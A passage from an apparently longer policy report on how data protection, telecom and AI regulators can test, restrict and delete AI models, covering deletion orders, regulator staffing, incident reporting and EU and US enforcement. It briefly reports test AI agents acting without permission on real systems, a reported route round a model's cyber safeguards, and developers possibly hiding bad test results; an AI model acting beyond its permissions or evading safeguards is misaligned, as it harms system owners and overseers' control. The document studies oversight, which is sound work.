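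The Rite Aid case also shows how regulators have expanded their use of deletion orders. Lee observes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that regulators first used the remedy when a company had collected data unlawfully and have since applied it more broadly. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid also covered what the system did to people. Regulators could in principle use such grounds to order the deletion of a model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to its training data.

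Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording would make a model subject to deletion if any of its training data was unlawful, even if that data contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. A large language model trained on billions of web pages would almost certainly fail this test. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much deletion would harm it and others, and whether a milder remedy would do. European authorities must already consider many of these factors under their proportionality test. As of 2025, no court had ruled on the deletion remedy.

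The PIPC's order against Alipay is the clearest example of a data protection authority ordering deletion. Kakao Pay had sent its users' data to Alipay three times in 2018 so Alipay could build its payment-scoring model, then every day from June 2019 to May 2024. Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions, and a Seoul court ruled against it in June 2026, according to Edaily. It is unclear whether Alipay has carried out the deletion.

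The main difficulty with a foreign company is checking that it has complied. Even in the Everalbum case, the public evidence of deletion is the company's own report, but an American regulator could take an American company to court if the report proved false. A Korean or Italian authority cannot easily search servers in another country, and a copy of the weights fits on a few hard drives. The authority has more influence if the company needs local partners. Once Kakao Pay stopped sending data, Alipay's model had no new records of Korean customers to score, so it had probably lost most of its use before the PIPC ordered its destruction.

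No data protection authority is known to have ordered a company to delete a large language model. In the DeepSeek case, the PIPC required the deletion of conversations sent abroad but not of the model (IAPP, *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*). European authorities have the power to order a model's deletion, and the Garante has an additional argument under Italian law, which forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules (EDPB, 2024). But an authority would first have to establish that the training was unlawful, and none has done so for web data in a decision that still stands. It would then have to justify taking the model away from every customer in the world.

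Deletion is even less useful when the weights are public, since DeepSeek could erase its own copies but people who had downloaded the model would keep theirs. Delay weakens the remedy even against a company that keeps its weights secret. By the time the Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024, OpenAI had replaced the model it used to launch ChatGPT. An order to delete only that model would have had little effect on the company, so for deletion to matter, the Garante would have had to show that the newer models were unlawful too.

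## Technical staff and the ability to test a model

To show that OpenAI's newer models were unlawful too, the Garante would have needed evidence about those models. It could have demanded documents containing some of that evidence, but it would have needed engineers, computers and access to the models to get the rest.

A regulator can examine a model in four ways. It can read the company's documents, test the service from outside as a user would, test the model with the developer's help, or examine the weights and training data. Each takes more skill than the one before, and usually more access.

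| Method | Staff | Computing power | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading documents** | Lawyers, and someone who can judge a test report | None | Power to demand information |
| **Testing from outside** | A few testers and a programmer | Ordinary computers | A user's account |
| **Testing with the developer** | Engineers, and experts in the danger in question | Heavy use of the model | The developer's agreement, or a power to compel it |
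| **Examining weights and training data** | Machine-learning engineers | Servers that can run the model, and secure storage | Power to inspect data and equipment, unless the developer has published them |

### What each method can find

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) works mainly from documents and companies' answers when it supervises AI products. A lawyer at Sweden's authority told Andrews that it usually also looks at how a company trained its model and where the data went. A regulator can learn from documents that a company never assessed a risk or had no legal basis for using certain data, but it can't easily learn that an assessment is wrong. X's reassuring assessment of Grok gave Brazil's regulator no warning of the sexual images.

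An outside tester opens an account, sends prepared requests and records the answers. This shows what users get, whatever the company's documents say. Rare failures are hard to catch this way. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand, a tester who sends 100 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester must send about 3,000. Sending that many by hand is tedious, so the regulator needs a programmer to automate it. The company may also change the product during the test, as X did in January 2026.

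A developer that helps can switch off the filters, provide an unreleased version and lift the limits on use. Testers can then find out whether the model lacks an ability or a filter is hiding it. They can also run more elaborate experiments, such as human uplift tests, which measure how much more people can do with the model than without it.

Testing a model takes a lot of computing power. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them a larger budget. A regulator that can run only a short test may therefore conclude a model is safer than it is. Testers also have to contain the model, as the institute learned when AI agents acted without permission during its tests.

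A regulator with a model's weights on its own servers can run the model repeatedly without the company's filters and try to extract personal data, and nobody can change the model during the test. To check what it extracts, it also needs the training data. Hamburg's authority pointed out that without this data, nobody can tell a recovered record from one the model made up. With access to the training images, a regulator could also determine whether Grok was trained on sexual images of children.

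A regulator that held the weights of a leading model would have to guard them, since anyone who stole them would have the model. The Garante is due to receive €2.5 million of public money to improve its cybersecurity in 2026 and 2027, but the money is for its existing systems.

Regulators can test a model without the developer's cooperation if its weights are public. DeepSeek told the Garante that EU law did not apply to it, but the Garante could still have downloaded one of DeepSeek's models and tested it. Such a test might have revealed personal data that the model had memorised. It would not have shown what DeepSeek did with Italian users' conversations on its servers, which was the Garante's main concern.

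The GDPR gives data protection regulators inspection powers. Gardhouse and colleagues list further powers that the AI Act and the EU's product safety rules give the authorities that supervise AI systems. These authorities can demand full access to documents and datasets, see source code under certain conditions, inspect without warning, and obtain product samples to take apart. All these powers are much harder to use against a developer whose staff and servers are in California or China.

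### What regulators have tested so far

The ANPD's test of Grok in January 2026 is the best-documented case of a data protection authority testing an AI product itself. The ANPD tested it from outside, as Ofcom planned to do with X.

That was enough to find out whether Grok would still undress people for an ordinary user, but not what the blurring in the images hid. X could have shown this in minutes by repeating the request with the blurring turned off, if the ANPD had been able to make it do so. The test was also of little use for finding out whether someone can extract personal data from the weights, which matters in privacy law. The EDPB spares regulators from having to answer that question by making developers prove that their models are anonymous.

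The earlier cases about consent, notices and age checks needed little testing, because an authority can establish many of the facts by reading documents and using the product.

The Garante has shown that it can investigate more familiar technical systems. In 2025 it suspended a facial recognition system at Milan's Linate airport, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026). Its investigation had found that the airport kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive, without giving them adequate control over it. The investigators had to understand where the system stored data, which takes technical knowledge but no expertise in testing models. The same year, the Garante found many deepfake services on the market that let people use someone else's voice or picture. It ordered the British Virgin Islands company behind one of them, Clothoff,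 to temporarily stop processing personal data. Clothoff generates fake nude pictures of clothed people, so the service itself was strong evidence against the company.

### Staff and money in Italy and Ireland

The figures below come from the Italian and Irish authorities' own reports on 2025, Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) and the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | Garante (Italy) | DPC (Ireland) |
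|---|---|---|
| **Staff at the end of 2025** | 198, including 16 on contract | 295 |
| **Money in 2025** | Spending commitments of €47.9 million | Funding of €29.1 million |
| **New work in 2025** | 6,604 complaints and 115,275 reports | 16,160 cases |
| **Technical specialists** | Staff figures by grade, not by skill | Recruitment of regulatory technologists at two grades |

The DPC's staff has grown by half in three years, from 196 people at the start of 2023. One deputy commissioner heads a team for regulatory technology, and another's responsibilities include the AI Act. But in 2025 new cases rose by 45%, while staff grew by about 18% and funding by only about €1 million. Part of the extra work arose because many people used AI to prepare their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complex.

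*Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the DPC compared itself with the European Commission when it asked for more money. The Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone, while the DPC had 280 people and spent €29.4 million a year on all its duties. The comparison served the DPC's request, but it is fair because both bodies deal with many of the same companies.

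Italy's parliament also authorised a larger staff for the Garante, which hired many people in late 2024. The Garante's spending rose by 17% in 2025, while its state funding fell by more than €3 million. By law, the Garante is entitled to half the proceeds from its fines, whereas the DPC keeps none of its own. Companies and others paid €37.8 million in 2025, so the Garante's half would have been nearly €19 million, about 40% of its spending, but it received €2.7 million. The full half would pay for a well-equipped technical team, although a regulator that depends on fines for its funding has a reason to impose more of them.

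Very little of the Garante's recorded workload reaches its AI unit, which received two complaints and six reports in 2025. The unit that covers online networks and marketing received more than 108,000 reports, nearly all of them about telemarketing. These figures understate the Garante's work on AI, much of which seems to go to other units. But they show how much other work a privacy regulator has to handle before it can test models.

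To improve its staff's knowledge, the Garante offered a course in 2025 on how AI systems work, taught by CINI, a consortium of Italian universities. The Garante also helps write international technical standards, including one on privacy in AI systems. This should help its lawyers read a developer's documents critically, but an introductory course won't teach them to test a large model.

### The EU AI Office and the UK's institute

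The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, fewer than the Garante and short of its own target of 140. Only some of them work on enforcement, and they include lawyers, economists and policy analysts as well as technical specialists. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models thought this far too few and proposed 200 people to implement the AI Act, half of them in the AI safety unit. Germany's draft AI law planned 100 posts for its national authority.

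The AI Office has trouble hiring because it must follow the Commission's slow recruitment procedures and faces pressure to balance nationalities. Pay is another obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries in US dollars.

| Employer | Base salary for technical roles |
|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | $52,000–$109,000 |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | $126,000–$175,000 |
| **METR, an American organisation that tests models** | $200,000–$340,000 |
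| **Leading AI companies' European offices** | $241,000–$422,000, and more than $724,000 in some roles |

The comparison is rough because the company figures come largely from salaries that employees report on websites, and because EU officials pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, which may narrow the gap in take-home pay. Still, the British institute's lowest salary is higher than the AI Office's highest, so a government can pay well above the Commission's rates even though it can't match the companies.

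Privacy regulators are probably in an even weaker position. The DPC's 2025 pay budget averages about €71,000 per employee across all grades, so a machine-learning engineer on a company salary would cost as much as several investigators.

The British institute also has priority access to national supercomputers. It was unclear in 2026 how the AI Office would get the computing power for its own evaluations, and the AI Act gives no guidance. Renting it from a commercial cloud provider could be risky when the tests involve sensitive data or a powerful unreleased model. The Commission has since promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, according to Schwab and colleagues.

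### Knowledge in one body, power in another

The British institute has the staff and computers that most regulators lack, but it has no statutory mandate and can't order a company to do anything. It tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it found that a model helped people write malicious software, it could tell the developer and publish the result, but it could not delay the model's release.

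Schwab and colleagues found the same split between testing and enforcement in almost all of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI models, but of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. None of the safety or evaluation institutes, which include those of Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia, has enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 bodies that governments created for AI can enforce anything, compared with nearly half of all 144 bodies in the mapping. Most enforcement power therefore lies with older regulators, such as data protection authorities and financial supervisors.

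The law seldom requires developers to prove anything to either kind of body. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six of them in binding law. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 provisions let the responsible party assess itself, and most of the provisions that call for safety tests don't say what counts as passing. Two provisions mention human uplift tests.

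These counts are based on what governments have written down and don't measure technical skill. An evaluation institute may have only a handful of staff, and a privacy regulator may employ good engineers whom no policy document mentions. But the counts do show that hiring more testers would not be enough, because in most of these jurisdictions the testers' findings have no legal consequences.

One argument for keeping testing and enforcement apart is that companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them. The British institute gets access to unreleased models without a law that requires it. But a company can refuse or delay voluntary access when it expects a bad result. Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research also rely on voluntary access. According to Schwab and colleagues, evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to test.

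A separate testing body could still affect enforcement if it had a duty to pass serious findings to a regulator that could use them. An accidental enforcer could use only findings that fell under the law it enforces. The UK's Information Commissioner could use a report that a model reveals people's addresses, but not a report that it writes malicious software.

### Can regulators borrow the skill?

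Regulators could get help from other public bodies, hire contractors, or make companies supply their own test results. All three already happen to some extent.

The Garante carried out 130 inspections in 2025, some with a special unit of Italy's financial police that deals with privacy and technology fraud. A draft decree would require the new AI authorities, led by the national cybersecurity agency, to agree with the Garante on how to share information, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The cybersecurity agency presumably has more people who can examine software, so this arrangement could be valuable.

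EU national authorities have a task force on ChatGPT, which they extended to DeepSeek in early 2025. The EDPB also runs a Support Pool of Experts that supplies outside specialists, and it called for new candidates in November 2025, according to a notice listed by amministrativo.it (2026).

Much of this cooperation consists of exchanging information. The GDPR lets several authorities investigate a company together, but the Garante took part in no such joint operations in 2025. It did receive 330 informal requests for assistance from other authorities and sent 54. A task force of regulators has only the skills its members bring, so meeting more often won't supply people who can test a language model if none of the members employs them.

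Regulators can hire contractors to test models. METR has a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems, one of five subjects on which the office sought outside help. METR had about 30 staff and worked almost entirely on risks from AI agents, which suggests how much work a single subject involves. Because METR also tests models by agreement with their developers, the AI Office has to watch for conflicts of interest. Contractors also cost money, and the Garante spent nothing on studies or consultancy in 2025. Contractors suit a regulator that already has legal power over the developer and lacks only the technical skill to use it.

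Sandboxes are a cheaper way to see a product early, since companies bring it to the regulator. Sweden's authority uses one to learn about AI products before launch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) set up an AI unit and a pilot sandbox in 2025. But companies with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

Requiring companies to hand over test results avoids that weakness and puts the cost on the developer. Under the EU's code of practice, the provider of a model with systemic risk (one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm) must describe to the AI Office how it will identify and reduce serious risks. By the time it puts the model on the market, it must also send the office a report that includes the model's evaluation results and the safeguards it has adopted. Such duties are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment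 provisions they identified require the result to be sent to a named authority.

When a regulator relies on a developer's own tests, the developer decides how to run them and describes the results. A regulator with no testers of its own would struggle to notice that a test was too easy or that the company had left out a bad result. Tax authorities have a similar problem with tax returns, so they audit some of them. A regulator could repeat a sample of the developer's tests. That would take far fewer people than testing every model from scratch, and the risk of an audit would discourage companies from submitting misleading reports.

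Repeating a test requires the same version of the model that the developer used, often with its filters off, so a regulator would need the power to demand it. In the EU, the AI Office is the natural place for a testing team because it already receives the reports, can fine the providers and has METR under contract. Privacy regulators would rely on it for results relevant to their own cases, such as evidence that a model repeats personal data from its training.

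## Risks these regulators can act on and risks they miss

Even a privacy or telecom regulator with good engineers can act only on dangers that its law covers. Three questions help to sort the risks:

1. Is an identifiable person's data used? If so, the data protection authority has a ground of jurisdiction.
2. Is a regulated service or kind of content involved? If so, a telecom or content regulator may have one, depending on the country's law.
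3. Does the danger exist before anyone deploys the model?

The answers about data and services show which regulators can act, and the answer about deployment shows how much they can achieve. One way to answer the deployment question is to imagine a developer who trains a model, saves the weights on a drive and never builds a product. If a thief who stole the drive could cause the same harm, the risk is in the model itself, and closing one service leaves that risk in every other copy.

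The table applies the questions to eight cases in a country with no dedicated AI regulator.

| Case | Identifiable person's data? | Regulated service or content? | Danger before deployment? | Who could act, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leak of ChatGPT conversations, March 2023** | Yes | Not in most countries | No | Data protection authority, for poor security or late reporting |
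| **A model recites a real address** | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Data protection authority, for disclosing the address without a legal basis |
| **A chatbot invents an accusation against a named person** | Yes | Sometimes, if a user posts it | Partly | Data protection authority, under the duty to keep data accurate |
| **Sexualised images of real people** | Yes | Yes, in many countries | Yes | Both kinds of regulator |
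| **A companion chatbot harms a child** | Yes | Depends on the country | Partly | Data protection authority, for missing age checks; a content regulator if its law covers private chats |
| **Claude weakens a candidate signature scheme, July 2026** | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| **Test agents act without permission on real systems, July 2026** | Only if an agent reached personal data | No | Yes | Usually neither |
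| **Help with biological weapons** | No | Only where such instructions are illegal content | Yes | At most a content regulator, over one service's answers |

### Cases with a ground for action

The ChatGPT leak is the kind of risk a privacy regulator is best able to handle. It came from a software bug, and the danger ended when OpenAI fixed the bug. The Italian and South Korean authorities could then concentrate on what OpenAI had failed to report.

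When a chatbot invents an accusation against someone, the regulator can order the operator to stop the chatbot from repeating that claim. The order does not change the model's tendency to invent things, so the next person has to discover and report a different falsehood.

To make a sexual image of a colleague, a user needs a model that can undress people in pictures and a photograph of the colleague. The model has this ability from the start, but a user supplies the photograph only when misusing the service. Regulators therefore have strong grounds to act, as the Grok cases showed, but usually only after there is a victim.

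Much of the danger of a companion chatbot comes from choices the company can reverse, such as what personality to give it, who may use it and what to filter. The Garante fined Luka over matters of this kind. A regulator that gets a company to check ages properly protects children on that service, whatever the model could say to them.

### Dangers without a ground

Nobody broke a privacy or telecom rule when an AI model found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or message is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a US government contest for signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview studied HAWK with occasional guidance from a researcher who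 was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. After about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, or about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to attack.

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the contest on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's data. The research was also useful because it found the weakness before the scheme became a standard. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), classes the finding as a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to harm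 but has not.

The model's ability to make this finding is worrying for regulators because someone could use a similar model to look for weaknesses in the encryption that banks and hospitals rely on. If criminals broke into a hospital through such a weakness, the data protection authority could investigate the hospital's security once patients' records had leaked. Its powers would not extend to the developer merely because the developer's model had found the weakness.

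The agents that acted without permission on real systems during tests raise a similar difficulty. If an agent had opened a file of customer records, the system's owner would have had a personal data breach and perhaps a duty to report it. Otherwise, privacy law would give regulators little basis to act. Telecom regulators had no public service to supervise either, because the agents were still in testing. Laws against computer misuse might apply, but the police enforce those.

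A model that helps someone make a biological weapon draws on scientific knowledge, not personal data. Some countries ban instructions for terrorist attacks, and their regulators might be able to make one chatbot filter its answers. Otherwise the developer decides how much help the model should give. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology questions, then spent several weeks narrowing it with advice from internal and external experts. It says that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company may have struck a good balance, but no privacy or telecom regulator had the power to check.

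Governments' written rules have a similar bias towards use. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions across twenty jurisdictions. Nearly four times as many concern how people use AI systems as concern what the systems can do, and none takes effect at a set level of capability. Rules for single sectors, such as finance or online safety, rarely deal with the model. Of the 97 such provisions the researchers counted, four treat a general-purpose model itself as the object of evaluation. Three are from Singapore and one is from Britain, and none of the four is enforceable.

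### Do impact assessments and erasure reach the model?

The table arguably makes privacy law look weaker than it is. Impact assessments and protection by design apply before training, when there is no product for anyone else to regulate. A data protection authority can also order a developer to erase an unlawful model.

Data protection regulators can use their powers to change an AI model itself. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission got X to stop training Grok on Europeans' posts, it affected what Grok could learn, and so every product built on it. No telecom regulator in the cases so far has intervened in how a company trains its models.

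But an authority can use these powers only against a danger connected with personal data. One test is whether the danger would remain if the developer removed all personal data from the training material. The model would no longer learn the rowing club treasurer's address, but it would still learn to write malicious software from code and technical manuals. It would also learn the same biology from a scientific paper if the authors' names were replaced with invented ones. A developer could therefore carry out a thorough impact assessment, design its training to protect privacy and still release a model that helps people attack computer networks.

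Good privacy practice, such as carefully removing personal data, can even reduce a privacy regulator's say over what a model does afterwards. Under Opinion 28/2024, the GDPR does not apply to running a model that the developer has shown to be anonymous.

An order to erase a model would destroy its dangerous abilities along with the personal data. However, the authority would have to justify the order by the seriousness of the privacy breach. If the breach were a pretext for removing those abilities, a court would probably annul the order. The developer could also train a new model with the same abilities on lawful data.

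The objection is strongest when a model does harm through what it knows about real people or how well it imitates them, such as by cloning voices, working out people's health or politics from their posts, or writing fraudulent emails full of accurate details about the recipient. In these cases, an authority can require the developer to assess the danger beforehand and change the model's design, which it cannot do for the signature scheme or the biological weapon.

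### How incident reporting works

Regulators also need to find out that something has gone wrong. Users complained publicly about Iruda, and the Grok images were visible to anyone on X, but many failures happen inside a company. A law can require the company to report them, and Schwab and colleagues break such a duty into four parts:

- **Addressee:** the body that must receive the report.
- **Trigger:** the event that creates the duty to report.
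- **Deadline:** the time the company has to do it.
- **Consequence:** what happens if the company does not report.

If one part is missing, the duty is hard to enforce. Without a deadline, for example, a company that stays silent doesn't break the rule on any particular day. Unlike most AI rules, the GDPR has all four parts, which is why the Garante could penalise OpenAI for failing to report the March 2023 leak.

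| Duty | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | Data protection authority | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Fine |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | Serious incident | Depends on severity | Fine |
| **EU AI Act, models with systemic risk** | AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
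| **Brazilian rules for the courts** | Another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Corrective measures |
| **South Korean guidelines for finance** | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could spread through the financial system | "Immediately" | None |

The researchers found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Nineteen have no stated consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a fixed deadline and a consequence. Two are EU law, and the third is the Brazilian resolution in the table, under which one part of the state reports to another.

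Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Two of them, France and Germany, rely on EU law, and the other eight, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, have no duty at all. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study has a binding rule in force that requires general-purpose AI providers to report serious incidents. The count excludes the United States, where California passed a law in 2025 on incidents involving the largest models.

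Reporting duties can also fall on companies that know little about the model. In India they apply to online platforms, suppliers, public bodies and companies that use AI, but not to the model's developer. For example, a platform can report that users are spreading illegal images but may not know why the model produced them.

### Old channels and their triggers

Governments often add AI to a reporting channel they already have. Eight of the 27 provisions do this, using channels for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, and online safety. This is quick and practical, since companies know whom to contact and the regulator already has power over them. But the events that require a report usually stay the same, so even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported to anyone if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

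The problem arises even in telecom networks, the area these regulators know best. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), Agarwal, who works in India's telecommunications department, and Nene examined the rules for Indian phone companies, which increasingly use AI to manage traffic, predict faults and handle customers. Rules made in 2024 under the Telecommunications Act give companies six hours to report a "security incident", meaning an event that poses a real or potential risk to telecom cyber security. India's general cyber rules and its data protection law also depend on security failures or breaches of personal data.

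Agarwal and Nene list twelve kinds of AI failure that could fall outside all of these rules. An AI system might repair the network in the wrong order after an outage and leave hospitals waiting, or misjudge seasonal demand and leave a crowded region with too little capacity. A model might also give one group of customers slower service than another. The service still works, nobody has broken in and no data has leaked, so the company has nothing to report.

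The study's evidence is limited. Most of its examples are plausible failures rather than documented ones, partly because phone companies prefer not to publicise their mistakes. The general cyber rules are also broader than the telecom ones, and the two researchers accept that the general rules would cover a complete network outage caused by AI. But their reading of the 2024 definition is straightforward, and under it the regulator cannot learn from the smaller failures. They recommend compulsory reporting of high-risk AI failures to an existing public body, which would keep the current reporting channel but change what triggers a report.

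Israel's authority for combating money laundering and terrorist financing tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when their suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so it can identify AI cases through an existing reporting channel. India's cyber response team has also added AI-assisted attacks to the events that companies must report within six hours.

Changing the trigger would not be enough to cover the test agents or the signature scheme. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by Agarwal and Nene, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that entered a real system and did no lasting damage would probably not qualify. The public knows about the July events because the British institute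 and the two developers chose to publish them.

No jurisdiction in the study has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers them, but the provider judges whether an event undermines its case that the model is safe enough. South Korea's financial guidelines go further and ask firms to report when they are concerned that an incident may occur, but the guidelines are voluntary and apply to only one sector.

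Each duty also covers only what a single company can see. If chatbots from five developers gave the same dangerous advice, each developer might treat its own case as minor, and Schwab and colleagues found no public body responsible for connecting the five cases.

### The EU AI Office's powers over models

Under the EU's general-purpose AI rules, the AI Office has jurisdiction over the model itself, so it does not have to show that a developer used personal data or ran a particular service. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and comes with two further conditions, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally be subject to the strictest duties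 in the EU but not in South Korea.

Providers of such models must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one. They must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that run it from attack. They therefore must address dangers such as help with biological weapons before anyone is hurt.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The highest GDPR fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, so a company could in theory pay more for mishandling personal data than for releasing a model with dangerous abilities.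 Under the Act, the office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

The AI Office is supposed to use these powers in stages. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that requests for documents come first, because the office needs reliable information to judge whether a provider is complying with the Act. A provider that gives no answer, or an incomplete or misleading one, can be fined for that alone. The power to impose such fines could have helped against X's reassuring assessments of Grok.

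So far the office has relied mainly on discussion. The European Commission calls its technical talks with providers the "first tool of choice", and most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises AI products in a similar way. A weakness of both approaches is that outsiders cannot see what the companies changed. The office's first reported formal step concerned how well AI companies protect their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that the office had only asked for information and had not announced any findings.

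The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For now, the EU can act on a powerful model under the AI Act but must rely largely on older laws for many of the products built on it.

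The AI Act may also be poorly suited to AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the legislators assumed an AI system's risks would stay fairly stable after release and that each company involved would have a clear role. An agent may use tools from several companies and behave differently in each new setting. The underlying model might pass every evaluation while the agent still does damage in a customer's systems. It is also less clear how the rules apply when an agent misbehaves in tests before the developer has put its model on the EU market.

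The AI Act leaves data protection authorities' powers intact but does not guarantee them contact with the AI Office about general-purpose AI models. Mazur, in *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, found no provision directly ensuring that either side tells the other when it opens a case on such a model. If the office found during an evaluation that a model recites home addresses, the authorities would have to rely on goodwill and a general EU duty to cooperate to hear about it. Mazur proposes requiring each side to notify the other, which would also reduce the risk of contradictory decisions about the same model.

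### The American export order

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but in June 2026 it took two of the most advanced AI models off the market within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes the letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on the evening of Friday 12 June. The department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

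The Commerce Department was an accidental enforcer too, since its order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law about sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The department did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Act lets the department notify a company by private letter that an activity now needs a licence. It had often done this to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never on anything like this scale.

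Export law was a plausible but awkward basis for controlling a chatbot. A model's weights are the easiest part to treat as an export, because a company can send them abroad like any other technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Rozenshtein doubts that this remote use counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also describes the rules as a strained fit. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that being able to obtain something is not the same as receiving it, and a model generates its answers only when a user asks.

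The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software weaknesses that the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government was then in a separate legal fight with Anthropic. Without a published order, outsiders could not tell whether the government had reacted to a real danger, overreacted or singled out a company it disliked.

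Fortune (2026) reported that the department relaxed the controls at the end of June and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company had added a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

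Even an order that took the models away from everyone ended up changing only the service and left the abilities in the weights intact. The government's action still had a wider effect than a privacy regulator's usual order, because the filter protects people wherever they use Fable 5 through Anthropic.

Other developers were soon affected. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a general launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contrasts this with an executive order of 2 June, which expressly stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it bases its argument largely on public statements and dates. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict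 a dangerous model, and wants Congress to set the conditions, including court review.

The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also on Lawfare, points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, the British institute could lose the early access its tests depend on, and the AI Office might have to demand access that Washington had forbidden a company to give.

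### Comparing the two routes

The American order was much faster because Commerce needed only one letter, while the AI Office has to collect information and normally talk to the provider before taking its strongest measures. If a model were already helping people make a weapon, the American route would be more useful. But acting that quickly meant Commerce gave no reasons that anyone could check. The AI Office enforces published duties, so a provider can know in advance what it must do and challenge a decision in court on that basis.

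Another difference is that the AI Office can act because a model is dangerous to anyone in Europe, whereas export law covers only foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, it could have kept serving them the model that the government considered too dangerous for foreigners.

Few governments could copy either approach with the same effect. Export controls work best on developers based in the country that imposes them, and few countries have a leading developer. Malaysia or Brazil could impose duties like the EU's, but a developer might find it easier to leave a smaller market than to change its model.

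Neither telecom nor data protection regulators can recall weights that a developer has already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export law can still help after publication, but only if governments apply it at the right chokepoints.

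## Arguments for and against giving these regulators the job

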